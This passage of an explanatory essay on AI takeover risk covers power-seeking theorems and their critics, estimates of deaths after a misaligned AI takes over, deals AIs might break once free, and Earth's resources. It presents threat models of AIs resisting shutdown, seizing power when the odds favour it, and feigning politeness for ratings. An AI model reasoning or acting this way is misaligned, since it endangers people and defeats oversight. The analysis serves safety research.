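The theorem supports Wesley on one point, since it still applies to a goal with a ceiling. Suppose the three endings score 1, 0.999 and 0, so that second best is almost as good as best. Survival still wins in four cases out of six, because the count depends only on which ending scores highest.

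But Eve's argument was also about downsides. Suppose that escaping the ghost always loses Pac-Man 0.01 points. In two of the four cases where survival was best, it gains him only 0.001, so he now does best by dying in four cases out of six. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which shuffles the whole score, including the penalty, so that in some versions he would lose the points by dying instead. Engineers who penalise a system for resisting shutdown would not shuffle the penalty, so the theorem doesn't settle what most goals would favour once designers penalise the dangerous options.

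This helps Eve only if the penalties become part of the trained system's goals. Turner and Tadepalli note that reward shapes a system during training but doesn't ensure that the system will keep pursuing reward in new situations. If engineers penalise a system for waste, it might learn to dislike waste, or only to avoid the kinds of waste they measured.

### What the philosophers made of it

Philosophers have mostly attacked the step from counting goals to predicting behaviour. David Thorstad criticised the theorems in a working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), and again in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). The later paper concentrates on the 2021 theorem, but Thorstad expects many of the objections to apply to the theorems that built on it.

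Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Similarly, power might be useful to an AI that doesn't seek it, and an AI might seek some power without seeking enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe requires an AI to seek that much power, and that the theorems don't establish that it would.

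Thorstad also objects to counting states. In the 2021 model, shutdown is a single state that an AI can never leave, which is why so few goals favour it. He replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an AI can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there, and designers could make AIs safe by telling them about it. The natural reply is that a sensible AI would see these states as much the same, but then we can infer little about what an AI will do from the number of states, including the fact that shutdown is only one.

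This is a good objection to the count, but it doesn't show that an AI would accept shutdown. An AI that wants to cure a disease can't do so while switched off, just as it can't while counting sheep. This simpler argument for avoiding shutdown depends on what the AI wants, not on how anyone counts the states.

Thorstad also objects that a shuffled version of an AI's goal may not be one the AI could easily have had. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers describes a person who would rather rob her, but that doesn't mean he nearly became that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her creates many more wicked versions of him without making any of them more likely. Similarly, an AI's training could make some goals far more likely than others.

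Thorstad reports asking GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer faster, and offers its refusal, which it based on sensible moral reasons, as evidence that AI can learn human values. Wesley could reply that the refusal shows the model knows what people want, but that the worry has always been whether it would care.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow takes a more neutral approach, asking how a rational agent would behave if its desires were random. Gallow finds that such an agent would lean towards leaving less to chance and preserving its own desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds some tendency to keep options open. But getting rid of people might close off options, because the AI would have fewer others to interact with.

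Other philosophers dispute parts of the theory that Gallow accepts. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal isn't failing to pursue a goal it still has. If they are right, an AI would have one less reason to resist retraining, though it might still want resources and object to being switched off. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's version of the theory needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that neither of two leading accounts supports the conclusion that powerful AI would be dangerous.

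In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends what he thinks is true in the original idea. He defines power as the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes. Suppose an AI can bring about any one of several outcomes with a probability of 50%, and more computers would raise this to 60% whichever outcome it chose. Unless the AI is indifferent between the outcomes, it will want the computers. Gallow had warned that such results can become tautologies, since being better able to get what you want, without giving anything up, is useful by definition. Tarsney answers that the results have practical consequences, because an AI that wants more power will accept some risk to get it.

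Tarsney admits that most real choices are less simple, because they open some options and close others. In those cases, nobody can say which choice gives an AI more power without knowing something about its goals. He finds the theory more useful for predicting an AI that has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which is the kind Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. He remains unsure how much weight to give the wider argument for catastrophe, partly because it is unclear how hard it will be to train dangerous tendencies out of AI.

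### When a modest AI would fight

Tarsney's point about risk gives a rough idea of how much protection a bounded goal offers. Suppose an AI thinks it has a 50% chance of achieving its goal by cooperating with people, a 60% chance if it successfully seizes power, and no chance if it tries and fails. It should then try to seize power if the chance of failure is below about 17%. If cooperation gives it a 99.9% chance and power would raise that to 99.99%, it should try only if the chance of failure is below about 0.09%.

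An AI that already has nearly everything it wants has little reason to start a fight it might lose. But this protects people only while they, or other AIs on their side, have some chance of winning. If a superintelligence were certain it would win, only the resources it would use up or lose in the fight, or some concern for people, would hold it back.

Developers may be able to influence how satisfied an AI is. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that an AI with unintended wants is not intrinsically dangerous if those wants take few resources to satisfy, but becomes dangerous when its best way to satisfy them is to get around its developers. Redwood compares such wants to hunger, which evolution made powerful but which people can now satisfy fairly cheaply. It proposes that developers satisfy these wants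 themselves, so that the AI has no need to get around its developers.

That would not be enough for an AI with even one unlimited want. How much an AI wants also matters for the sceptics' suggestion that it would find better resources in space. An AI with unlimited wants has a reason to take Earth's resources as well as those in space, while one that is content with a few solar panels or a billion paper clips may need neither.

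## The view that an AI could take control and leave people alive

An AI with unlimited wants has a reason to take Earth's resources, but it might also have some slight reason to keep people alive, and sparing them might take very few of those resources. Some researchers who take AI takeover seriously therefore doubt that it would end in extinction. They agree with the sceptical forecasters about extinction but are much less hopeful that people would stay in charge.

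Paul Christiano thinks a takeover is reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but puts the chance nearer 50% than 99%. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill about half of the people then alive on average. He puts the chance that it would kill everyone at about 25%. He describes the piece as "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic.

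Greenblatt's definition of a takeover leaves out AIs that gain power through deals with people and largely keep their side of them.

### Why a low price is not enough

Christiano and Greenblatt both guess that keeping people alive would delay an AI's expansion into space by something like a month and reduce its eventual resources by around a billionth or less. The small size of the loss wouldn't be enough to make an AI spare people, because one that cared nothing for them and gained nothing by keeping them alive would have no reason to accept any loss.

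Soares makes this point in *But why would the AI kill us?*, which is about an AI that is completely indifferent to people. Greenblatt agrees that an all-powerful AI with no motive to keep people alive would end up killing everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial growth.

They disagree about how likely complete indifference is. Christiano argues that when so few resources are at stake, even a tiny preference for or against people would matter more than those resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano thinks most societies would spend far more than that on many odd aims, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

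However, a slight concern for people wouldn't necessarily lead an AI to set aside a slight share of its resources for them. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* pointed out that a billionth of the reachable universe might be a galaxy of a hundred billion stars. If an AI valued each human life as much as a thousandth of a star, eight billion people would be worth eight million stars to it, and it would still let them all die to gain the galaxy.

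Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of concern, one that would lead an AI to give up a tiny fraction of its resources however rich it became. He thinks people often care in this way, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. Another reader thought this was a human quirk that a superintelligence would be unlikely to share. Nobody knows which kind of concern, if any, a superintelligence would have. Keeping people alive would take only a small share of its resources, but this protects them only if it has the kind of concern Greenblatt describes.

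### A trace of care

The most direct reason for an AI to spare people would be that it cared about them a little. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, and Christiano argues that they care a little about weaker creatures. He estimates that humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources protecting what such creatures want. He therefore thinks it would be surprising if AIs were almost certain to care a million times less.

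Christiano also expects an AI's motives to be messy. A mind with many unrelated concerns is more likely to include a weak concern for others. Such a weak concern would interfere so little with the AI's other aims that training would create little pressure to remove it. AI systems also learn by imitating people, many of whom are kind, and developers reward them for seeming kind. These points don't guarantee kindness, but Christiano thinks they make it unreasonable to put its probability near zero.

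Christiano takes one counter-argument seriously. Evolution shaped human kindness while our ancestors were not very clever, but developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. If being kind ever lowered the AI's score, further training might eliminate its kindness. Christiano replies that this would happen only if the training included enough cases in which kindness was a real disadvantage.

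Competition between AIs could have a similar effect, since AIs that spent no resources on people might outgrow those that spent some. But an AI that planned far enough ahead could compete as hard as the others and be kind to people after it won, which would help them only if they were still alive by then.

Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he doubts that people would enjoy the result. He says he might spend $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into creatures that understand friendship. An AI with a similar attitude to people might replace them with something it liked better. One reader of Greenblatt's post imagined an AI filling computers with crude simulated humans who praise its work all day.

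In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI that behaves well 95% of the time is not therefore 95% good. It could behave well today for many reasons that would not lead it to give people anything later. For example, a system might be polite because politeness earns it high ratings, and stop being polite once it controlled the ratings.

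Christiano thinks Soares makes kindness sound harder than it is. Someone who tries to help a weaker creature and learns that it regards the help as no better than murder will normally try something else, even without a perfect theory of what the creature values. This reply is convincing if the AI cares about what people want, but not if it merely likes having something human-shaped around, and training could produce either kind of AI. After discussing this with Christiano, Soares moved somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI might keep people and alter them to suit itself instead of killing them. Greenblatt would still count many such cases as deaths, because he includes any change that turns someone into an extremely different person without their informed consent.

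### Bargains with people

An AI that didn't care about people might still spare them as part of a deal. Before any takeover, people could offer it things such as computers, legal rights and the chance to keep running. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill proposes that developers train AIs to be very risk-averse, pay them for their work, and build institutions that let people make credible contracts with them. A risk-averse AI would prefer a modest but certain income to a gamble on ruling the world.

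These proposals are mainly ways to prevent a takeover. If an AI took over anyway, people would depend on it to keep promises they could no longer enforce. Soares imagines someone who has locked up an AI that wants only paper clips and offers to release it in exchange for half the universe. The AI agrees, and once it is free it can keep its word or take everything.

Some theories of rational choice recommend keeping your word in such cases, because you would never have got the deal if the other side had foreseen that you would cheat. Soares accepts the principle but says it doesn't help here, because it works only if the person with the key can tell an AI that will keep its word from one that won't. If the person would have released either kind, the AI gets twice as many paper clips by cheating. Soares thinks that anyone who understood an AI's mind well enough to tell the difference could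 probably have built a trustworthy AI in the first place.

An AI might try to solve this problem by rewriting its own goals so that it really cared about the people who could switch it off. That could make sense even for an AI that wanted only paper clips, since it would make none while switched off. But people would have to check that its goals had really changed, which is the same difficulty.

Soares's argument is weaker if something other than mind-reading enforces the deal. If many AIs of similar strength shared the world with people for years, an AI that cheated them might lose the trust of the other AIs. This deterrent would last only while AIs needed partners and people were among the partners worth having. Soares expects a sufficiently capable AI to stop trading with people once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner.

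### Keeping options open

Killing everyone is hard to undo, and an AI that had just taken over would know much less than it would later. It might discover some use for people, perhaps in science. *Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter to a future AI, argues that an AI able to turn whole planets into computers should expect to learn a great deal more, and so should avoid destroying things it might later want. Rebuilding the living world could take more resources than preserving it, and resurrected humans would be less inclined to trust the AI that had killed them.

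But an AI could keep its options open without keeping people alive, by storing their genes and detailed scans of their brains. A reader of Greenblatt's post argued that stored copies would be more useful than living people, because the AI could offer them to a wider range of buyers and restart them later. Greenblatt answered that keeping people physically alive would not be much more of a burden than scanning them. Either way, the main burden is the delay while the AI gathers everyone into shelters or scanners.

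Even if he is right about how much an AI would give up by keeping people alive, the value of keeping each additional person falls quickly. An AI could learn from a few thousand living humans most of what it could learn from eight billion. If its only motive was curiosity or caution, it might therefore keep a small sample and let everyone else die.

### Others who might want people alive

An AI might also spare people out of caution about other powerful agents. If it spread through space, it might meet aliens, or AIs built by aliens, and some of these might care what had happened to humanity. They might buy living humans from the AI, or be more willing to deal with it if it had spared its makers. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would save people's brain states and sell them to aliens. He adds that people who ask why an AI would kill them usually want to know whether it would leave them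 alone, not whether they might end up in an alien zoo.

A stranger version of the idea doesn't require the two sides to meet. Suppose another civilisation, beyond any possible contact, has built an AI that shares its values. The civilisation could work out that other worlds had been less lucky, and decide to make some paper clips for any paper-clip AI that spared the people who built it. The paper-clip AI could work out that such a civilisation probably exists, and spare people to get the paper clips. Philosophers call this acausal trade, because neither side can physically affect the other. Each side acts on its prediction of what the other would do.

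An AI might also spare people in case it was in a simulation. Christiano suggests that humans who survived could run simulated AIs that wrongly believed they had defeated humanity, and reward any that behaved kindly. An AI that had really won couldn't be sure it wasn't one of these, and being kind would use few of its resources and could earn it the reward if it was.

Soares replies that a civilisation that wanted happy people could create them at home with fewer resources than it would have to give a distant AI. He adds that it would struggle to know what to offer, since one misaligned AI might want paper clips and another giant gold obelisks. He also argues that a superintelligence could probably tell it was in the real world, because the real world contains far more computing power than any simulation of it could supply. A reader of Greenblatt's post compared the argument to Pascal's wager,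 which is weaker if there are many possible gods who want different things. Likewise, some distant agents might prefer humans in storage to humans walking about, and a few might even reward an AI for making people suffer.

Soares's strongest objections are to the hope that an AI would give people a large part of the universe. People could survive on far less, so even a few weakly interested buyers might be enough. Soares says he can't rule out with high confidence that humanity would get a small future on an asteroid or in an alien zoo. Still, nobody has observed these buyers, and it is hard to see what evidence could show how likely they are to exist or what they would buy.

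### How Greenblatt reaches his estimates

Greenblatt considers three ways in which a takeover could kill people.

| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth after the takeover | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| AIs that want people dead or drastically altered | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts | 25% of people on average, if growth doesn't kill everyone | 5% |

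He begins the estimate for industrial growth with an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He then gives a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. The AIs might be so impatient that even a month's delay mattered more to them. They might be racing one another, so that any AI that slowed down to spare people would risk falling behind. Or they might never act on the motive, since people and organisations rarely do a good job on their lowest priorities.

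These figures give about a 70% chance that a small motive to spare people exists and is enough. Greenblatt then raises the odds of survival a little, because some AIs might care about people much more strongly and others might not want to grow quickly. That leaves a 25% chance that growth kills a large share of people.

The last column adds up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. That adds roughly 25 percentage points and brings the average death toll to about half of all people.

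In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt later gave separate estimates for the two main sources of an AI's small motive to keep people alive. He gave a 35% chance that AIs would care enough about people for their own sake to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping them alive. He gave a 75% chance that trade would give AIs enough reason to do so, provided that they cared about such trades and nobody outbid the buyers. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 84%, close to his original figure. But he accepts that they are linked, since both depend on how commonly minds care whether others live.

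So his optimism depends heavily on trade. Someone who accepted his 35% but gave no weight to distant buyers would get roughly a 70% chance that industrial growth kills a large share of people. After further thought, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that growth would kill more than half of humanity to about 35%, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%.

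Even the original estimates are far from the sceptics' forecasts. If a takeover has a 25% chance of causing extinction, the sceptics' median forecast of 0.12% by 2100 requires a takeover to be only about 0.5% likely. A forecaster who thought a takeover 20% likely would put the chance of extinction at 5%, so the case for survival after a takeover cannot justify very low forecasts on its own.

### What survival would mean

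In the best of these outcomes, an AI would leave Earth much as it is and expand elsewhere. In a worse one, it would move people into shelters and then boil the oceans. It might instead scan people's brains and run the copies as computer programs, or keep a small captive population for study.

Greenblatt doesn't count it as death if an AI turns someone into a program and the person consents, or would accept the change after reflection, but does count it as death if the copy is stored and never run. One reader observed that many religious believers would probably prefer an ordinary death to being copied and traded to aliens. An AI that kept 4,000 people alive in captivity would have caused extinction by the XPT's definition but not by Greenblatt's, which requires every human to be dead within 300 years of the takeover.

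Even a comfortable life on a protected Earth could be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. People could not remove the AI from power, would need its permission to settle other worlds, and would be safe only as long as it chose to protect them. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, also part of their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that most of the unlikely scenarios in which people survive would still be catastrophically bad.

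Greenblatt and Christiano don't offer their lower figures as reassurance. Greenblatt thinks people should act much the same now whether a takeover would kill 25% of humanity or 90%. Christiano says the chance of billions of deaths is unacceptably high whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%.

One reader of *But why would the AI kill us?* thought the difference mattered greatly for what researchers tell the public. Most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. If death is not nearly certain, the reader argued, saying that it is will mislead them, just as climate activists would mislead people by claiming that one missed emissions target will kill everybody. Soares rejected the charge. He said he hadn't thought deeply about these questions, because he mostly cares about making the future of the universe good, but that he saw no plausible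 future for humanity after such a takeover that didn't involve something he would call death.

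## Is Earth worth taking when the universe is so large?

One XPT team asked why an AI would think of its resources as confined to Earth when far more lie outside it and machines might have a natural advantage in space. Blake and Flint made much the same point in the 2023 study. If they are right, an AI could have nearly everything it wanted without touching anything people need, and it would matter much less whether the AI cared about people.

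### How little of the total is on Earth

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. By the time its light reaches Earth's distance, it has spread over a sphere with a radius of 150 million kilometres, and Earth blocks a disc with a radius of about 6,400 kilometres. Dividing the area of the disc by the area of the sphere, with both distances in metres, gives Earth's share:

π × (6.4 × 10⁶)² ÷ [4π × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²] ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

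Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light, which is 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, or 8,500 times the power humanity uses. The Sun's whole output is 19 trillion times what humanity uses.

| Resource | On Earth | Total | Earth's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts | 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts | 4.5 in 10 billion |
| Mass of the planets | 6.0 × 10²⁴ kg | 2.7 × 10²⁷ kg | 0.2% |
| Mass of the planets and the Sun | 6.0 × 10²⁴ kg | 2.0 × 10³⁰ kg | 3 in a million |

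The last row matters if an AI mainly wants to compute. In *On Eating the Sun* (2025), Jessica Taylor points out that the theoretical limits on a computer's speed and memory rise with the energy in its mass, and that the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. Beyond that are the Milky Way's other 250 billion or so stars, and then other galaxies.

Machines are also better suited to space than people are. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) studied how a civilisation could spread between galaxies. A spaceship carrying couples and a factory could settle new worlds, but it would weigh thousands of tons and the passengers might fall out with each other. Armstrong and Sandberg think a machine that could copy itself from local materials might weigh only 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. They compare it to an acorn, which can weigh a gram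 and grow into an oak. Such a machine would need no air or food, and it could lie inert for millions of years on the way.

Earth is an inconvenient place to get materials for use in space. Lifting a kilogram clear of Earth's gravity takes about 63 megajoules, compared with about 9 for Mercury's. Sunlight at Mercury's distance is nearly seven times as strong as it is here, and night and clouds don't interrupt a solar collector in orbit. Mercury also has no inhabitants who might object. An AI that left Earth alone would give up a tiny fraction of the resources it could have, and would avoid a conflict with a species that has nuclear weapons.

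### The billionaire's $77

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky answers a version of this argument that he had heard from effective accelerationists, a loose movement in favour of faster AI development. He imagines superintelligences that surround the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell or, more realistically, a swarm of separate collectors that captures nearly all of a star's light. If they left a gap so that Earth still got its sunlight, they would lose 4.5 ten-billionths of the energy they collect.

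Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion at the time, and the same share of that is $77. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault would hardly miss the $77 but will not send it to you unless he wants to.

Yudkowsky adds that an AI that wanted people alive wouldn't need a large Solar System. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 billion watts, around one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing their food takes much more, but Earth gets enough sunlight for that too. An AI that didn't care about people would do slightly better by taking their light as well. He is right about both AIs, but the size of the Solar System does matter for an AI in between, which cares a little about people and would not give up much for them.

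Yudkowsky also considers whether people could trade for their sunlight. Economists have known since David Ricardo that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Each wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, it works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

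The calculation assumes that both countries survive and keep what they own. Trade saves Freedonia one hour in 26, but Freedonia might gain more by seizing Sylvania's kitchens. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but that work wasn't always worth the cost of their hay, and some horses were sent to glue factories. People could keep their sunlight by trading only if they used it to make something that superintelligences valued more than what the superintelligences could make with the same light. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if people could do this.

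One reader who discussed *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* objected to the comparison because Arnault does give money away. Another put his gifts at around $100 million, a share of his wealth over a million times larger than Earth's share of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky replied that his point was narrower. Arnault gives to causes he has chosen, but he could not spend $77 on everything, because his money would run out before he had paid for three billion things and there are far more than that to pay for.

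A better objection was that people would be asking to keep something they already had, not asking for a gift. The reader who made it suggested a different story, in which you start a company that earns $77 a year, Arnault seizes it and builds it into one that earns $170 billion, and you ask him for $77 a year to live on. The real Arnault would probably agree to that. This answers Yudkowsky's point about the billions of other things the money could buy, because an AI that takes over the Solar System has to decide what happens to Earth. But the story still relies on Arnault having some sympathy for the person he ruined.

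Another reader made a point that supports Yudkowsky's argument: an AI that cares a little about people may not care enough to keep them alive. If an economy is taking Earth apart, someone has to manufacture the air, food and shelter that used to be freely available. An AI willing to use only a small amount of resources to keep people alive might then let them die, because their survival would require more.

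As long as people can still do an AI some harm, the small gain from taking Earth is also a reason not to try. If seizing Earth's sunlight carried even a one-in-a-billion risk of losing everything, an AI would lose more on average than it gained.

Yudkowsky points out that even if some AIs were content with a solar panel in the woods, companies would go on to build others. Earth's sunlight would be safe only if every AI able to take it chose not to.

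### What an AI would use first

Earth's small share of the universe's resources is a poor guide to what an AI would use first. In the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues, a participant called Xander argued that the AI, its factories and its energy supply would all start on Earth. The AI would need resources from Earth to reach those elsewhere.

The energy stored in living things would be more useful to an AI early on than later. Soares estimates in *But why would the AI kill us?* that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, though he gives the figure from memory and says he hasn't checked it for years. If it holds on average for the whole planet, burning everything alive on Earth would yield about 1.5 × 10²³ joules. The Sun gives off that much in less than half a millisecond, so an AI with a Dyson sphere would have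 almost no use for it. But it would meet humanity's present energy use for more than 200 years, so it might interest an AI that had only just taken over.

An AI could use both Earth and the rest of the universe, so Soares thinks an indifferent one would harvest the biosphere as long as doing so yielded more energy than it used.

This is a good answer to anyone who compares Earth's resources with the universe's, but it doesn't show that an AI would need to strip Earth. The AI needs only enough industry to start growing somewhere else, and starting with more makes little difference. If space industry doubles every year, starting with ten times as much equipment saves a little over three years, and a hundred times as much saves less than seven. How much an AI would damage Earth before expanding into space therefore depends on how much it minds waiting.

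### How fast an AI could expand, and what waiting would lose

Armstrong and Sandberg give some idea of the speeds involved. Their plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use the power to mine the planet, launch the material into orbit around the Sun and turn it into more collectors, which beam back power for more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the collectors convert a third of the sunlight they catch, that a tenth of the resulting energy goes into launching material, and that each batch takes five years to process and put in place.

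The first panels would supply about 3 billion watts, roughly the output of a few large power stations. On these assumptions, the machines would take Mercury completely apart in 31 years, removing most of the mass in the last four. The power available would more than triple each year on average. The finished swarm would contain less than 0.1% of the mass of the planets and nothing from Earth except what the first machines brought with them.

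The swarm could then send two probes to each of 760 million galaxies. With fusion rockets, the most demanding of the main designs, this would take about six hours of the Sun's output, the figure in the paper's title.

Nobody has built a machine that can do any of this. Armstrong and Sandberg assume only that the technology will be available some time in the next few millennia. They think their weakest assumptions are about rocket efficiency and the amount of dust between galaxies. The energy needed also depends heavily on the weight of the payload. With 500-ton machines instead of 30-gram ones, the launches would take between about 750 and 11,400 years of the Sun's output, depending on the rocket, which is still a short time for an AI that expects to last for billions of years.

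Their figures also allow a rough estimate of what an AI would lose by waiting. As the universe expands, distant galaxies move permanently out of reach. Probes launched now at 99% of the speed of light could eventually reach about 4.1 billion galaxies, the farthest of which are 13.3 billion light-years away today. Each year of delay reduces that maximum distance by about one light-year. The volume within reach shrinks by three times the fractional change in its radius, or about one part in 4.4 billion, so each year of delay loses roughly one galaxy.

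A month's delay, Christiano's guess at what sparing people would involve, would lose the AI about one in every 50 billion stars it could otherwise reach. That fraction is tiny, but it amounts to some 20 billion stars. The sunlight that reaches Earth is less than a billionth of the Sun's output. An AI with ambitions on this scale might therefore notice the delay, even though it would hardly notice the loss of Earth's light or materials.

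The arithmetic supports Flint's view that an AI in a hurry should leave Earth quickly. But such an AI would also have reason to use anything on Earth that would speed its departure, including things people need.

A pessimistic example gives a rough upper limit on what an AI would lose by keeping Earth habitable. Suppose it had to start its expansion with a hundredth of the industry it could otherwise have built here. If its industry grew by 30% a year, it would take about 18 years to make up the difference and would lose about one part in 250 million of the reachable universe. If its industry tripled every year, it would catch up in a little over four years.

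These calculations apply to an AI that is patient, wants as much as possible in the long run and has no rivals. They change completely if it has rivals. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano writes that moving a few days faster would gain a society of AIs almost nothing overall, but could win one of them a much larger share. He thinks war between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, ahead of an indifferent AI taking people's resources. Soares doesn't particularly expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could get far enough ahead to end them quickly. If he is right, the winner would have less reason to rush, though it would still need some reason to be careful.

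### How growth on Earth could kill people by accident

Christiano also thinks the by-products of rapid industrial growth are a much more important danger to Earth than a Dyson sphere, and a more plausible one. Heat is the simplest by-product to calculate, because nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) calculated how this heat would affect an Earth-like planet whose civilisation kept using more energy.

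The calculation starts with the 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy that people used in 2022, which averages about 2 × 10¹³ watts over the year. Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at 1,360 watts per square metre, or 340 when averaged over the whole globe, including the night side. Earth reflects about 30% of that and absorbs the remaining 238 watts per square metre. Multiplied by Earth's surface area of 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, this comes to about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. The waste heat from human energy use is therefore about 0.02% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, and contributes very little to global warming at present.

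To get rid of extra heat, the planet has to radiate more, and it can do that only by getting warmer. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, which gives a simple formula:

warming = T × [(1 + h)^¼ − 1]

Here h is the waste heat divided by the absorbed sunlight, and T is the temperature at which Earth radiates to space, about 255 kelvin. The table shows the results for different growth rates in energy use. Energy use has grown by an average of about 2% a year during the industrial era.

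| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Growth in energy use | Warming | Years at 2% growth | Years at 30% growth | Years if use doubles annually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60-fold | 0.6 °C | 207 | 16 | 6 |
| 10% | 600-fold | 6 °C | 323 | 24 | 9 |
| 20% | 1,200-fold | 12 °C | 358 | 27 | 10 |
| 100% | 6,000-fold | 48 °C | 439 | 33 | 13 |

The scenario in the first row would be a nuisance, adding about 2.4 watts per square metre, slightly less than the 2.7 that Balbi and Lingam give for the greenhouse gases people have added so far. The scenarios in the next two rows are much worse. Balbi and Lingam cite models in which a rapid warming of about 6 °C is enough to make biodiversity collapse worldwide, and a study suggesting that 12 °C would make large parts of Earth too hot for humans and most other mammals. At around 42 °C, the planet could start to lose its oceans to space.

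At 30% growth a year, warming would rise from the 0.6 °C in the first row to the 12 °C in the third in eleven years, so an AI could do enormous harm just by building on Earth for a decade too long.

The table assumes that the energy comes from a source such as nuclear fusion, which adds heat that Earth would not otherwise receive, and that machines use all of it on Earth. The 30% growth rate is only an illustration, and nobody knows how fast an AI's industry would grow. Temperatures would lag behind the figures shown because the oceans take time to warm, but the formula also leaves out feedbacks that would trap more heat, such as the extra water vapour that warmer air holds.

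The choice of temperature also matters slightly. Balbi and Lingam use 288 degrees, the average at Earth's surface, which would raise the first figure to 0.7 °C and the last to 54 °C. They also compared their formula with a climate simulation for the continental United States and western Europe. The formula gave 0.36 °C and the simulation gave between 0.44 and 0.54 °C, so the table's figures may be a little low.

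Solar power heats the planet less, because most of the sunlight it uses would have warmed Earth anyway. The extra heat comes from light that dark panels absorb but the ground or clouds would have reflected. But sunlight is limited. Covering the whole planet with perfectly black panels would warm it by about 24 °C and leave nowhere to grow food.

An AI could also offset waste heat equal to 10% of absorbed sunlight by using mirrors in space to block 10% of the light, and many crops would survive the dimmer light. An AI that cared slightly about people might well do this. One that didn't care might still want a cooler planet for its computers, but it would have no reason to stop at a temperature that suited people.

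The same arithmetic partly supports the sceptics. Earth overheats after a 6,000-fold increase in energy use, while the Sun could supply a 19-trillion-fold increase. An AI that wants to keep growing must therefore eventually move most of its industry off the planet, and the danger to people depends on how late it does so.

### Leaving early, building here first, or enclosing the Sun

The objection is strongest for an AI that leaves Earth early. If it can launch a small package of self-copying machines, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, it gives up very little by leaving Earth's mines, farms and air alone. Its industry in space might soon grow faster than any it could build here. The AI would then not endanger people by taking resources, though it might still fear that they would build a rival.

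The abundance of resources in space protects people much less if an AI has to build on Earth first. It is likely to do so if launches are expensive or self-copying machines are hard to make, and it would then need more mines, power stations and land for some time before it could leave. People might survive because the AI left soon enough or cared enough to control the side effects, but not merely because there were more resources elsewhere. The sceptics' suggestion that it could use the resources in space instead assumes that it can already get there.

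An AI could surround the Sun with solar collectors without using Earth's materials, but a complete swarm would leave Earth in the dark. Even an AI that left Earth early might build one, since the Sun is by far the nearest large source of energy. In Armstrong and Sandberg's 31-year plan, most of the collectors would go up in the last few years, so people would notice little change in the daylight until then.

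Soares writes that the biosphere would then freeze, but the swarm would have to get rid of waste heat, which might prevent this. If it radiated the heat evenly in all directions, Earth would receive roughly as much energy as it does now, but as invisible infrared. The oceans could stay liquid. Plants would still die without light, and people would starve unless someone supplied them with lamps and power.

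A gap in the swarm wouldn't be enough, because Earth would then receive both sunlight and infrared. Together they would deliver about twice the energy Earth gets now, which by the formula above would warm it by about 48 °C. The AI would also have to direct its waste heat away from Earth.

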